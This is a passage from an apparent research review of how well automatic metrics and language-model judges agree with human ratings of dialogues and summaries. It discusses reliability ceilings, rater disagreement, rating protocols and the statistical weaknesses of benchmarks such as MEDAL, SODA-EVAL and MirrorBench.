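Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this ceiling without assuming that raters disagree equally about every item. The ceiling is the square root of the share of variance in the average ratings that is not due to noise. The method estimates the noise from the spread of the individual ratings on each item. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. To check the method, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into random halves and correlated the two halves' average ratings. The squared ceiling should equal this correlation, and it was within 0.01 on three datasets and 0.04 too low on the fourth.

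The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from a weak metric or from noisy ratings. The speech-quality model DNSMOS Pro had a correlation of 0.39 with listeners' ratings on speech recordings with bursts of distortion, against 0.87 on all recordings. The corresponding ceilings were 0.70 and 0.95, so noise explains only part of the drop. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives an equivalent limit and notes that a metric near it has little room for real improvement, even if its correlation is well below 1.

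A metric can correlate with average human ratings more strongly than individual raters do. If single-rater reliability is 0.3, one person's scores have a correlation of √(0.3 × 0.56) = 0.41 with the average of three other people's. A metric that reaches 0.5 does better than that person but is still far below the maximum possible correlation of 0.75.

Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling, √Rₖ, estimates what it would be with perfectly reliable ratings. On USR-TopicalChat, two raters' overall scores have an average correlation of 0.72, which gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94. The correction raises USR's correlation only from 0.41 to 0.44, so rater noise does not explain why it is low. Larger panels also help make up for poor agreement. Two raters agree far less on GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues than on HUMOD, but the ceilings are about 0.91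 and 0.97 because GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues has at least eight raters per response and HUMOD has three.

The correction becomes unstable when agreement is low. In Lan and colleagues' ratings of a Transformer's replies to film dialogue, the average correlation between two volunteers was 0.14, and BERT-RUBER's correlation with the ratings was 0.35, which the correction raises to 0.62. But with only 100 replies, the true agreement could easily be 0.05 or 0.25, which would make the corrected value 0.96 or 0.50.

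### Rater agreement on FED and DSTC9

Researchers often blame noisy ratings when a metric does worse on one dataset than on another. *FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics that score whole dialogues on both FED and DSTC9. Its own metric combines models of coherence, likability and topic depth. The table gives Spearman correlations with overall quality.

| Metric | FED | DSTC9 |
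|---|---|---|
| FineD-Eval | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| DEAM | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| USL-H | 0.24 | 0.20 |

One of the two reasons they give is rater agreement, which was 0.56 to 0.58 on DSTC9 and above 0.8 for most qualities on FED. If these figures are correlations between single raters, the highest correlation a metric could reach with the averaged ratings is 0.89 on DSTC9, with three raters, and 0.98 on FED, with five. The difference in rater noise would then lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.61. Even if 0.57 were the reliability of the averaged DSTC9 ratings, the expected correlation would be about 0.5, more than twice the observed value.

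Their other reason, dialogue length, may matter more. DSTC9 conversations average 28 utterances, compared with 13 in FED, and many metrics cut off long texts. FED also includes conversations between two people, which widens the range of quality. The high agreement among FED's raters may be partly due to the protocol, since Mehri and Eskenazi dropped one of the five ratings whenever the raters disagreed.

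### One judge and two panels

The ceiling formula assumes that all raters are trying to measure the same thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested what happens when they aren't. The data come from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model. Its score is the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

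The table gives Pearson correlations. "Experts" and "crowdworkers" mean the average rating of each panel.

| Scores compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

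The same scores for the same summaries make a judge look useful or worthless, depending on which panel of raters they are compared with. The gap between panels is smallest for fluency, at 0.41 (interval 0.34 to 0.47, from resampling whole articles).

Narayanan ruled out several simple explanations:

- The crowd ratings are not just noise, because each crowdworker's ratings predict the other four's well.
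- The judge is not too weak, because the experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the judge does. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the one with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.
- The crowdworkers did not simply give one overall impression for all four qualities. Their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores.
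- They did not rate by length either, since summary length had a correlation of at most 0.09 with their ratings.

The next table shows how much of the variance in each set of scores lies between the 16 systems and how much between the 100 articles. Each range covers the four qualities.

| Scores | Between systems | Between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
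| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowd ratings do not detectably depend on which system wrote a summary, so a system-level correlation with them would be meaningless. They do vary with the article, and Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article share.

The judge and the crowdworkers also disagree about which of one system's summaries are better, so the missing system differences are only part of the explanation. For coherence, separating the pooled correlation into between-system and within-system parts implies that the judge's correlation with the crowd within a single system is between about -0.02 and 0.10.

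An error in the data could produce the same pattern. If the released file attached the crowd ratings to the wrong systems within each article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and differences between articles would remain, but differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the file by recomputing agreement within each panel, but such an error would not change that agreement. The SummEval paper had also reported a correlation near zero between the two panels, but it used the same ratings.

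Correcting for reliability doesn't show whether the ratings measure the intended quality. The average crowd rating has a reliability of about 0.83 for every quality, so the correction raises the judge's correlation for coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033. Reliability measures only whether similar people following the same procedure would give the same ratings. Cumlin's check has the same limit, because it splits a single group of raters in two.

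The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and independently. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second, against 0.49 for the crowdworkers. Because the procedures differed, the experiment doesn't show that experts are better raters than crowdworkers. The experts' final ratings are also not independent, since they could see one another's scores, so the usual formula overstates their reliability.

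Narayanan used only one dataset, of summaries, and one family of judges. An earlier, similar result comes from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently. But in the closest evidence from dialogue, the two groups of raters largely agreed. In the first Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, volunteer Amazon employees scored the chatbots about 20% lower than ordinary users did, but the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.93. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* cites this result but notes that the organizers did not report how many judgments it was based on. The chatbots may also have differed enough in quality for any two groups to rank them alike.

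### Strict raters and repeatable scores

Raters disagree partly because some are stricter than others. If 0.3 of the 0.7 error variance in the first example comes from differences in strictness, subtracting each rater's own average reduces the error variance to 0.4. With three raters per response, this raises the reliability of the average from 0.56 to 0.69 and the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.83. It works only if all raters see a similar mix of responses. If one person rated only the best chatbot, subtracting that person's average would also remove the chatbot's real advantage in quality.

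*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that raters differed more in strictness than the dialogues differed in quality, so a simple reliability coefficient was low or zero. Fitting a model with a separate term for each rater showed consistent differences between dialogues on every quality rated. Single ratings were still unstable, and the paper warns that a language-model judge that matches them has probably learned noise.

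In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues present a rating protocol that addresses the same problem. Each crowdworker talks with six chatbots in random order and rates each conversation immediately afterwards. Workers rate their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 100, for example that the chatbot was fun or repetitive. One of the six chatbots is a decoy that gives random replies with some of the words replaced. If a worker's ratings of the decoy are not significantly lower than their ratings of the other chatbots, the researchers discard all that worker's ratings. They then standardize the remaining scores using each worker's own mean and standard deviation.

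"Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems" reports two runs of its whole rating procedure on ten chatbots, five models with and without an assigned personality. The overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969 (95% Fisher confidence interval 0.87 to 0.99). For individual rating statements, the correlation ranged from 0.65 ("robotic") to 0.96 ("fluent"). These correlations compare each chatbot's average over about 100 conversations, and averaging cancels most of the noise in single ratings. Agreement between two workers on the same set of conversations was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Tests of which chatbot in a pair was better gave the same conclusion in both runs for 82% of pairs.

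The filter removed 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. Some of those removed may have been careless, but others may have given too few ratings to show a significant difference.

Ji and colleagues then compared several metrics with the average human scores for the ten chatbots. The intervals are again calculated with the Fisher formula.

| Metric | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
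|---|---|---|
| FED | 0.590 | -0.06 to 0.89 |
| USR | -0.230 | -0.75 to 0.47 |
| BLEU-4 | -0.883 | -0.97 to -0.57 |

With ratings this repeatable, a metric's system-level correlation could be as high as √0.969 = 0.98, so rater noise can't explain the weak result for USR. But ten systems are too few to say much about FED or USR, especially since they are five models in two versions each.

BLEU-4 has a strong negative correlation with the human ratings, so the chatbots people preferred tended to have less word overlap with the references. The comparison is imperfect because the BLEU scores come from the ConvAI2 test set and the human scores come from live conversations. The two best-rated models also pick replies from a stored pool, and such replies can be good without resembling the reference.

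### Questions, scales and rating methods

HolisticEval, GRADE and USR all correlate highly with coherence ratings on Pang and colleagues' DailyDialog set, but Yeh and colleagues found that all three do poorly on coherence in FED. They suspect that the two groups of raters understood "coherence" differently, but could not check because Pang and colleagues did not publish their exact instructions. The DailyDialog raters also judged replies to single utterances, while FED's coherence ratings are for whole conversations, so the metrics may simply handle long conversations badly.

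Rating scales differ even within a dataset. In the USR data, raters answered yes or no on whether a response was understandable and used knowledge, scored naturalness, interest and use of context from 1 to 3, and scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A coarse scale lowers the Pearson correlation because it gives the same rating to responses of different quality. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution and that a single rater makes no errors and uses every point on the scale equally often. A perfect metric then has a correlation of 0.94 with ratings on five points, 0.89 on three points, and 0.80 on two. If the rater instead says yes to 90% of responses on the two-point scale, the correlation falls to 0.58.

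A finer scale helps only if raters can use it. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected ratings of replies from recent models, including GPT-5, to conversations written by professional script writers. In their paid pilot studies, raters found a five-point scale for similarity of style confusing, so the final version has three levels. Raters also struggled to say which of two sensible replies was more reasonable, so that question became yes or no. The scale for similarity of content kept its five points. Five people rated each reply, and averaging their yes-or-no answers recovers some of the lost detail.

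*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compares four ways of rating the same 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. In its own method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each chatbot turn shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. In the other three, raters score each turn from 1 to 5, score the whole conversation from 1 to 5, or choose between two conversations. Raters came from one pool of 125 experienced annotators. The table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly (p < 0.05), using 32 conversations per chatbot or per pair.

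| Method | Pairs separated, average over all questions | Pairs separated by overall quality | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels for each turn | 3.3 | no such question | 15.2 |
| Scores for each turn | 3.3 | 4 | 19.9 |
| Scores for the conversation | 2.3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Choice between conversations | 0.8 | 1 | 4.4 |

The 15.2 minutes cover only the behaviour labels that Finch and colleagues kept in the final version. Raters also agreed more on most behaviour labels than they did with the other methods, and the labels as a set better predicted the quality scores that students gave their own conversations.

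These results matter for metrics because system-level correlations treat the human ranking as correct. With 32 conversations per chatbot, whole-conversation scores for overall quality separated only one of the six pairs of chatbots, so a metric could disagree with much of that ranking and be no less accurate than the ratings. However, a protocol that finds more significant differences is not always better, because chatbots may differ in how often they change the subject without differing in quality. The tests on behaviour labels also compare proportions of turns, which probably treats turns from the same conversation as independent and makes the method look more sensitive than it is. The study covers only four chatbots and one pool of raters.

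No rating method is best for every comparison. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the chatbot BlenderBot with three variants: one without a minimum reply length, a much smaller one, and one without fine-tuning on dialogue. The table shows how often raters preferred the original.

| Compared with | Choice between replies at each turn | Choice between conversations | Yes or no for each reply | Score for the conversation |
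|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Having raters choose between replies showed the benefit of fine-tuning most clearly, while having them compare whole conversations best detected the effect of reply length. Smith and colleagues consider a method better if the original chatbot wins more often, which assumes that the original is in fact better. That assumption is doubtful for the smaller model, because an earlier comparison found no significant difference between it and the original.

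They also found that a chatbot's scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, so they had all four chatbots rated at the same time. Scoring whole conversations was the least repeatable of their methods. If a team rates one generator this month and another the next, a change in the pool of workers can look like a difference in quality. A metric that doesn't predict that apparent difference would then correlate less with the ratings.

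### Items on which raters disagree

*Beyond Correlation* by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (not the speech-quality study with the same main title) examined how language-model judges perform when human raters are certain or uncertain. In one task, five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 among people and 0.74 between the judge's majority label and theirs. On the 60% of items where all the people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among people and 0.85 between the judge and people. On the 14% of items with the least human agreement, it was 0.04 among people and 0.39 between the judge and people.

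Elangovan and colleagues conclude that uncertain items create the illusion that automatic judges match people, but part of the pattern comes from sorting the items by human agreement. People agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, though a sixth rater would sometimes disagree with the other five. The sorting also pushes human agreement towards zero in the group with the most disagreement. The random labeller in their simulation is better evidence. It appeared to agree with people as well as they agreed with each other when many items were uncertain, and it clearly did worse only as consistent items became more common.

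For the SummEval summaries, the judge G-Eval's relevance scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the median expert rating where all three experts gave the same rating, and 0.40 where all three gave different ones. For coherence, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.56, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.40). Noise in the ratings probably explains part of the fall for relevance. A narrower range of ratings where the experts disagreed may also explain some of it, since they agreed more often on very high and very low ratings.

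The older view treats such disagreement as error around a single correct rating, so the remedy is more raters and a better average. Another view treats some of it as information about the text or the raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, reviews this debate and cites evidence that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings.

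Averaging ratings can completely hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose that half the raters like short replies and give four responses 5, 4, 2 and 1, while the other half like detailed replies and give them 1, 2, 4 and 5. Every response averages 3, so a metric that predicts either group perfectly cannot correlate with the average. Adding more raters in the same proportions would make the average more precise without changing this.

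Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, offer some support for the second view. They trained models to predict from the text alone how much raters would disagree about offensive language. The predictions had a moderate positive correlation with the actual variance, so some texts are more likely than others to produce disagreement. Items with directly opposing ratings were harder to predict. These results don't prove that the raters hold different views, because a confusing text could also produce more random error.

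Averaging ratings is reasonable when raters disagree because of slips or differences in strictness, and for a general ranking of chatbots if the raters resemble the intended users. It is a poor choice when groups of users want different things. For such cases, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing distributions of ratings. They group items by median human rating, then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and automatic ratings in each group. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If people give 60% fives and 40% fours to a group of items and an automatic judge gives only fours, it is 0.40. The final score is the average divergence across groups, weighted by group size.

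This kind of comparison can reveal a fault that correlation misses. The judge Mistral Large had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median ratings of coherence, but it almost never gave a 5, which was the experts' median rating for 24% of the summaries. The comparison pools the items in a group, so a judge can match the overall distribution while rating individual items wrongly. The researchers recommend reporting correlations as well.

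To test whether groups of raters really differ, researchers need each person's ratings and group membership. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate language-model judges, and only SummEval made it possible to compare two panels on individual items. Some of the others remove disagreement before release. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three most similar of up to five ratings, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

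## Tests of language models as judges of dialogue

The first researchers to use large language models as judges of dialogue tested them on the same rated datasets as earlier metrics and reported high correlations with human ratings. LLM-Eval, which uses a single prompt, reached a correlation of 0.71 for the overall quality of conversations in FED. Mendonça and colleagues argue that such datasets make judging easy because most contain responses from old, weak generators.

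They illustrate this with a FED context in which one person mentions chatting with clients on the internet and the other asks what service they provide. The older chatbot Mitsuku replied by asking whether there was only one. GPT-4 rated that reply 2 out of 5 overall, but for the same context it gave Claude 3's reply a 5 and Llama 3's a 4. A judge can do well on FED by spotting replies like Mitsuku's, which current chatbots rarely write.

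The correlation of 0.71 also comes from only about 124 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.79. The trained metric FineD-Eval reached 0.66 on FED, which is within that interval.

### GPT-4 on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote

To test judges on better text, Mendonça and colleagues took 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of short social conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines. Three people from their laboratory, two of them authors, judged whether each dialogue was fluent, coherent and consistent with common sense, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

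None of the three raters found a fluency problem in any dialogue. Because their fluency ratings did not vary, the correlation with the judges' scores is undefined. The judges agreed with the raters on 97% to 100% of the dialogues, but a judge that always answered "fluent" would agree on 100%.

The table gives the other correlations. The intervals are calculated with the Fisher formula.

| Prompt and model | Coherence | Common sense | Overall (Spearman) | 95% interval for overall |
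|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Researchers' prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 | -0.01 to 0.37 |
| Researchers' prompt, GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.53 |
| Researchers' prompt, Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
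| Researchers' prompt, Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.39 |

With 100 dialogues, a correlation must reach 0.197 to be significant. The correlations for the overall scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B under the researchers' own prompt fall just short of that, as do four of the eight correlations for coherence and three of the eight for common sense.

The coherence column shows how a correlation can mislead when problems are rare. By majority vote, 12 of the 100 dialogues were incoherent. With the researchers' prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged one dialogue and was right, while GPT-4 flagged six and was right about two. GPT-4 found twice as many incoherent dialogues, yet its correlation is 0.17, lower than GPT-3.5's 0.27. The usual formula gives p = 0.006 for GPT-3.5's correlation, but a single dialogue flagged at random would be incoherent 12% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.12.

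In Mendonça and colleagues' table, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is clearest for overall quality, where it appears under all three prompts. For coherence, GPT-3.5 has a higher correlation than GPT-4 under two of the three prompts, and for common sense, the two sizes of Llama have the same correlation. These results contradict the paper's statement that larger models consistently did better on coherence and common sense.

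Some of GPT-4's misses were clear errors. In one dialogue, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then says that they will both still live in the same region. The raters marked it incoherent and gave it 2 overall, while GPT-4 identified no fault and gave it 5. Another miss arguably reflected information the raters lacked. GPT-4 marked down a dialogue in which someone wants to patent a catalytic converter, because the device already exists. The researchers counted this as a mistake because the fact isn't common knowledge.

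The drop in correlation from 0.71 on FED to 0.38 on SODA fits the objection about weak generators, but the two datasets also differ in raters, instructions and conversation length. SODA's dialogues also have no real user, so nobody in them complains when a reply makes no sense.

### GPT-4 as the standard

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) built a much larger test, *SODA-EVAL*, from the same source. GPT-4 listed the problems in each of 122,648 responses from 10,000 SODA dialogues, then rated the response from 1 to 5, at less than one cent per response. It found no problem in 75% of the responses and gave 81% the top score. The most common problem it listed was a lack of coherence, in 7% of responses.

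Three human raters checked each of 200 GPT-4 verdicts on problems and accepted 86% on average, though they agreed only moderately with one another (Cohen's kappa 0.36). Separately, five raters scored 100 responses, and their average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4's (interval 0.62 to 0.81).

The researchers then showed the five raters GPT-4's list of problems and let them revise their scores. The correlation with GPT-4 rose to 0.82, and the raters agreed more with one another. They revised scores only for responses in which GPT-4 had reported a problem, and most revisions lowered the score. The raters may have noticed real faults that they had missed, or they may have deferred to the list. A control group that saw invented problems could separate the two explanations. Without such a group, only the correlation of 0.73 from before the revisions is independent evidence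 for GPT-4 as a judge.

This benchmark scores every other model by its agreement with GPT-4, not with people. The small open model Phi-3-mini had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4's ratings before training on them and 0.59 afterwards. If the trained model agreed with people only because it copied GPT-4, its correlation with human ratings would be about 0.43 (0.59 × 0.73, GPT-4's own correlation with those ratings).

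Mendonça and colleagues also ran the judges on older human ratings, and the results complicate the objection about weak generators. GPT-4 Turbo had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 on single responses in FED, but only 0.41 on the Topical-Chat ratings from DSTC10, although many of the generators there are also old. The lower figure is close to GPT-4's 0.38 on the SODA dialogues. Weak generators therefore don't guarantee a high correlation, and FED may be easy to judge for other reasons as well.

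### MEDAL

The largest of these tests with human ratings is *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), which covers English, Chinese, German, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Two language models simulated human users, each with a scene, a personality and a mood. A third model checked every user turn and sent unnatural ones back for rewriting. The simulated users talked with eight open chatbots of 3 to 72 billion parameters. After the researchers removed dialogues in which the simulated user broke role or mixed languages, 35,927 remained.

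GPT-4.1 labelled all of these dialogues for eight kinds of problem and rated their overall quality. The researchers used its labels to pick 100 dialogues per language, so that the set covered each kind of problem, a range of overall scores and all eight chatbots. Linguists and computational linguists then rated the 600 dialogues, with two raters per language except for German and Spanish, which had one each.

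Twelve language-model judges rated the same dialogues. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each judge's ratings with the human ratings of overall quality. It pairs each model with a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Without reasoning | Correlation | With reasoning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.453 | o3 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 0.458 | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.452 |
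| Kimi-K2 | 0.411 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.421 | Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.356 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.282 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.404 |

With 600 dialogues, the confidence interval for o3's correlation with human ratings is 0.41 to 0.53. The leading judges are too close to rank. Even if the scores of o3 and GPT-4.1 correlated with each other at 0.9, a Williams test of the difference between the two judges' correlations with human ratings would give p = 0.16.

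Mendonça and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better judges, except for OpenAI's models and, on overall quality, Qwen. The cleanest comparison is GPT-5 with reasoning on or off, because nothing else changes, and it does better by 0.006 without reasoning. The DeepSeek models differ significantly whatever the correlation between their scores, but they differ in more than reasoning.

Judges did much worse at finding specific problems. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged dialogues that really have the problem) and recall (the share of problem dialogues that the judge flags):

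F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even the best judges had an F1 below 0.4 for detecting missing empathy and lapses of common sense. A judge that finds 30% of the problems and is right in half the cases it flags has an F1 of 0.375. Human raters, compared with each other, did significantly better than the best model on every kind of problem except uninterpretable replies. Judges came closest to people on factual errors, which leave more visible evidence in the text.

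Judges looked as good as people at recognising dialogues without problems, but a high score on this is easy to get when problems are rare. If 10% of dialogues have a problem, a judge that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.95 for the class without problems. The judges also had very different thresholds for flagging problems. DeepSeek called 3 of the 600 dialogues uninterpretable, while Gemini 2.5 called more than 150 incoherent.

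### What follows from choosing items with one judge

Problems were rare among the 35,927 dialogues, so a random sample of 600 would have contained few. Using GPT-4.1 to find them was practical, but it biases the results in GPT-4.1's favour.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 dialogues contain a lapse of common sense, and a judge finds 200 of them and wrongly flags 300 other dialogues. Its recall is 40%. If researchers then build a test from 100 dialogues that it flagged and 100 that it did not, about 40 of the flagged dialogues and about 3 of the others will contain a lapse. On this test, the judge would find 40 of 43 lapses, a recall of 93%.

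The test contains almost none of the 300 lapses that the judge missed, so other judges get little credit for finding the kind of lapse it overlooks. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark over-represents the problems GPT-4.1 could detect. Yet they defend choosing GPT-4.1 by noting that it had the highest overall recall of all the judges on the benchmark. Selecting lapses this way would tend to produce that result even if GPT-4.1 were no better than the other judges.

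The same procedure probably raised the correlations for overall quality. In the full collection, GPT-4.1 gave the top score to more than 80% of dialogues in every language except German, where it did so for 70%. Balancing the scores made them vary more, which is the reverse of range restriction. GPT-4.1's Pearson correlation on the benchmark is 0.48. On a random sample, it would be about 0.34 if GPT-4.1's scores vary 1.5 times as much on the benchmark as in the full collection, and about 0.26 if they vary twice as much. Other judges' correlations would fall less, to the extent that their scores differ from GPT-4.1's.

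German and Spanish each had only one rater, so nobody can estimate how reliable those ratings are, and a low correlation in either language could come from the judge or from the rater. A single rater's strictness also affects the correlation over all languages together. If the German and Spanish raters were each one point stricter than the others, and ratings within each language had a standard deviation of 1, a judge with a correlation of 0.50 in every language would have a correlation of only 0.45 over all six.

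Even with two raters, 100 dialogues is a small sample for comparing languages. A correlation of 0.45 in one language has a confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.59, and a lower correlation in another language would differ significantly from it only at about 0.20 or below. Mendonça and colleagues advise caution in such comparisons for similar reasons.

### How applied studies check their own judges

Most researchers who use a language model as a judge do so to score a chatbot or benchmark they have built. Three such studies from 2026 compare the judge with people on a sample of their own material but give no confidence intervals for the agreement. The table adds approximate intervals, calculated with the Fisher formula by treating the items as independent and the weighted kappas as correlations.

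| Study and quality | Human-rated items | Statistic | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryMI, progress | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| StoryMI, depth | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| StoryMI, adherence to method | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.11 | -0.07 to 0.28 |
| StoryMI, coherence | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.10 | -0.08 to 0.27 |
| StoryMI, naturalness | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.01 | -0.17 to 0.19 |
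| StoryMI, empathy | 120 dialogues | Pearson | 0.01 | -0.17 to 0.19 |
| MirrorBench, highest of eight | 100 episodes | Spearman | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| MirrorBench, lowest of eight | 50 episodes | Spearman | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Dialogue-SWEBench, naturalness | 360 dialogues | Weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Dialogue-SWEBench, coherence | 360 dialogues | Weighted kappa | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.58 |

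A study needs about 220 independent items to estimate a correlation near 0.5 to within ±0.1. Only Dialogue-SWEBench has more than 220 items, and they aren't independent.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, generated counselling conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with clinical training rated 20 dialogues from each of six models, and GPT-5-Nano rated the same dialogues on the same six scales. Meng and colleagues write that the judge can reliably assess depth and progress. Its correlations with the experts on these scales are 0.37 and 0.43 in the paper's table, but 0.33 and 0.36 in its text. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation, and by Arawjo's rule of thumb a judge below 20% is too poor to use. The paper's significance marks fit a sample of about 100 dialogues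 better than 120, and the smaller sample would make every confidence interval slightly wider.

Rater noise doesn't explain the near-zero correlation for adherence to the method, because the two experts agreed well on it (weighted kappa 0.79) and a perfect judge could have reached about 0.94. The empathy scores were probably too uniform to produce a strong correlation. The experts' average empathy scores for two of the six models were 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5. A second judge, GLM-5, gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues an average of 4.98, so it rated at most about one in fifty of them below 5.

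Meng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5-Nano favours its own dialogues. It scored them 0.24 points lower on average than GLM-5 did, but that alone can't rule out favouritism, because GLM-5 might give higher scores in general. For dialogues from the other five models, GPT-5-Nano's scores were only 0.13 points lower than GLM-5's on average, so if anything it scored its own dialogues more harshly.

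In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models that play users resemble real users by having Claude Sonnet 4 compare the simulated user's turns with a real person's. They checked two of their measures against blinded human ratings under four conditions. The eight Spearman correlations range from 0.53 to 0.70 and are all significant, which they take as proof that the agreement is consistent across datasets and models. But three of the four conditions have only 50 episodes, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that agreement could differ greatly between conditions.

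For the condition with the highest correlation, the researchers chose the 100 episodes partly by judge score, to cover the whole scale. As with MEDAL, this widens the spread of scores. If the judge's scores varied 1.5 times as much in the sample as in ordinary episodes, the correlation of 0.70 would correspond to about 0.54 in normal use. The check also covers only one judge. When the researchers changed the judge but kept the same simulated user, the average score for similarity to a real user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81.

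*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tests coding agents that must question a simulated user to find out what is wrong with a piece of software. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, rated each conversation from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence. People rated 30 conversations for each of 12 combinations of model and agent. If the judge's scores and the human ratings each had an intraclass correlation of 0.3 among conversations from the same combination, the 360 conversations would count as about 100 independent ones. The confidence interval for the correlation between the judge's and people's coherence ratings would then be 0.35 to 0.64.

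King and Flanigan also report that the judge ranked pairs of systems as people did in 100% of cases for naturalness and 84% for coherence. These figures cover only the pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, 42 of the 66 for naturalness and 51 for coherence. If the judge ordered the remaining pairs at random, its accuracy over all 66 would be about 82% and 77%. Some of the differences were also easy to see. One model gave the user no reply in a quarter to a third of its conversations, and GPT-5 often repeated parts of its hidden instructions. A team comparing two good agents can't assume the same accuracy.

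Language-model judges are hardest to check on long dialogues, which are also where people most want to replace human raters. *MultiTalk* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 104 test cases, averaging 33 minutes each, in which a speech model plays a named participant in a real recorded meeting with several people. A language-model judge reads the transcript with the model's turns inserted, and the final score is based entirely on its ratings. One person would need more than 56 hours to go through all the cases once at normal speed, and the correlation between that person's ratings and the judge's would have to reach 0.19 to be significant. Part of the score depends on which of four roles the participant has in the meeting. If the cases were divided evenly, each role would have 26, and the threshold within a role would rise to 0.39.

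The study of voice assistants wrongly treats overlapping confidence intervals as evidence of parity, and the study of personalised dialogue misinterprets its Williams tests in a similar way. The voice assistant study is still a better example to follow than the three studies in the table, because it publishes its intervals and computes them by resampling whole sessions.

### Judges compared with one more human rater

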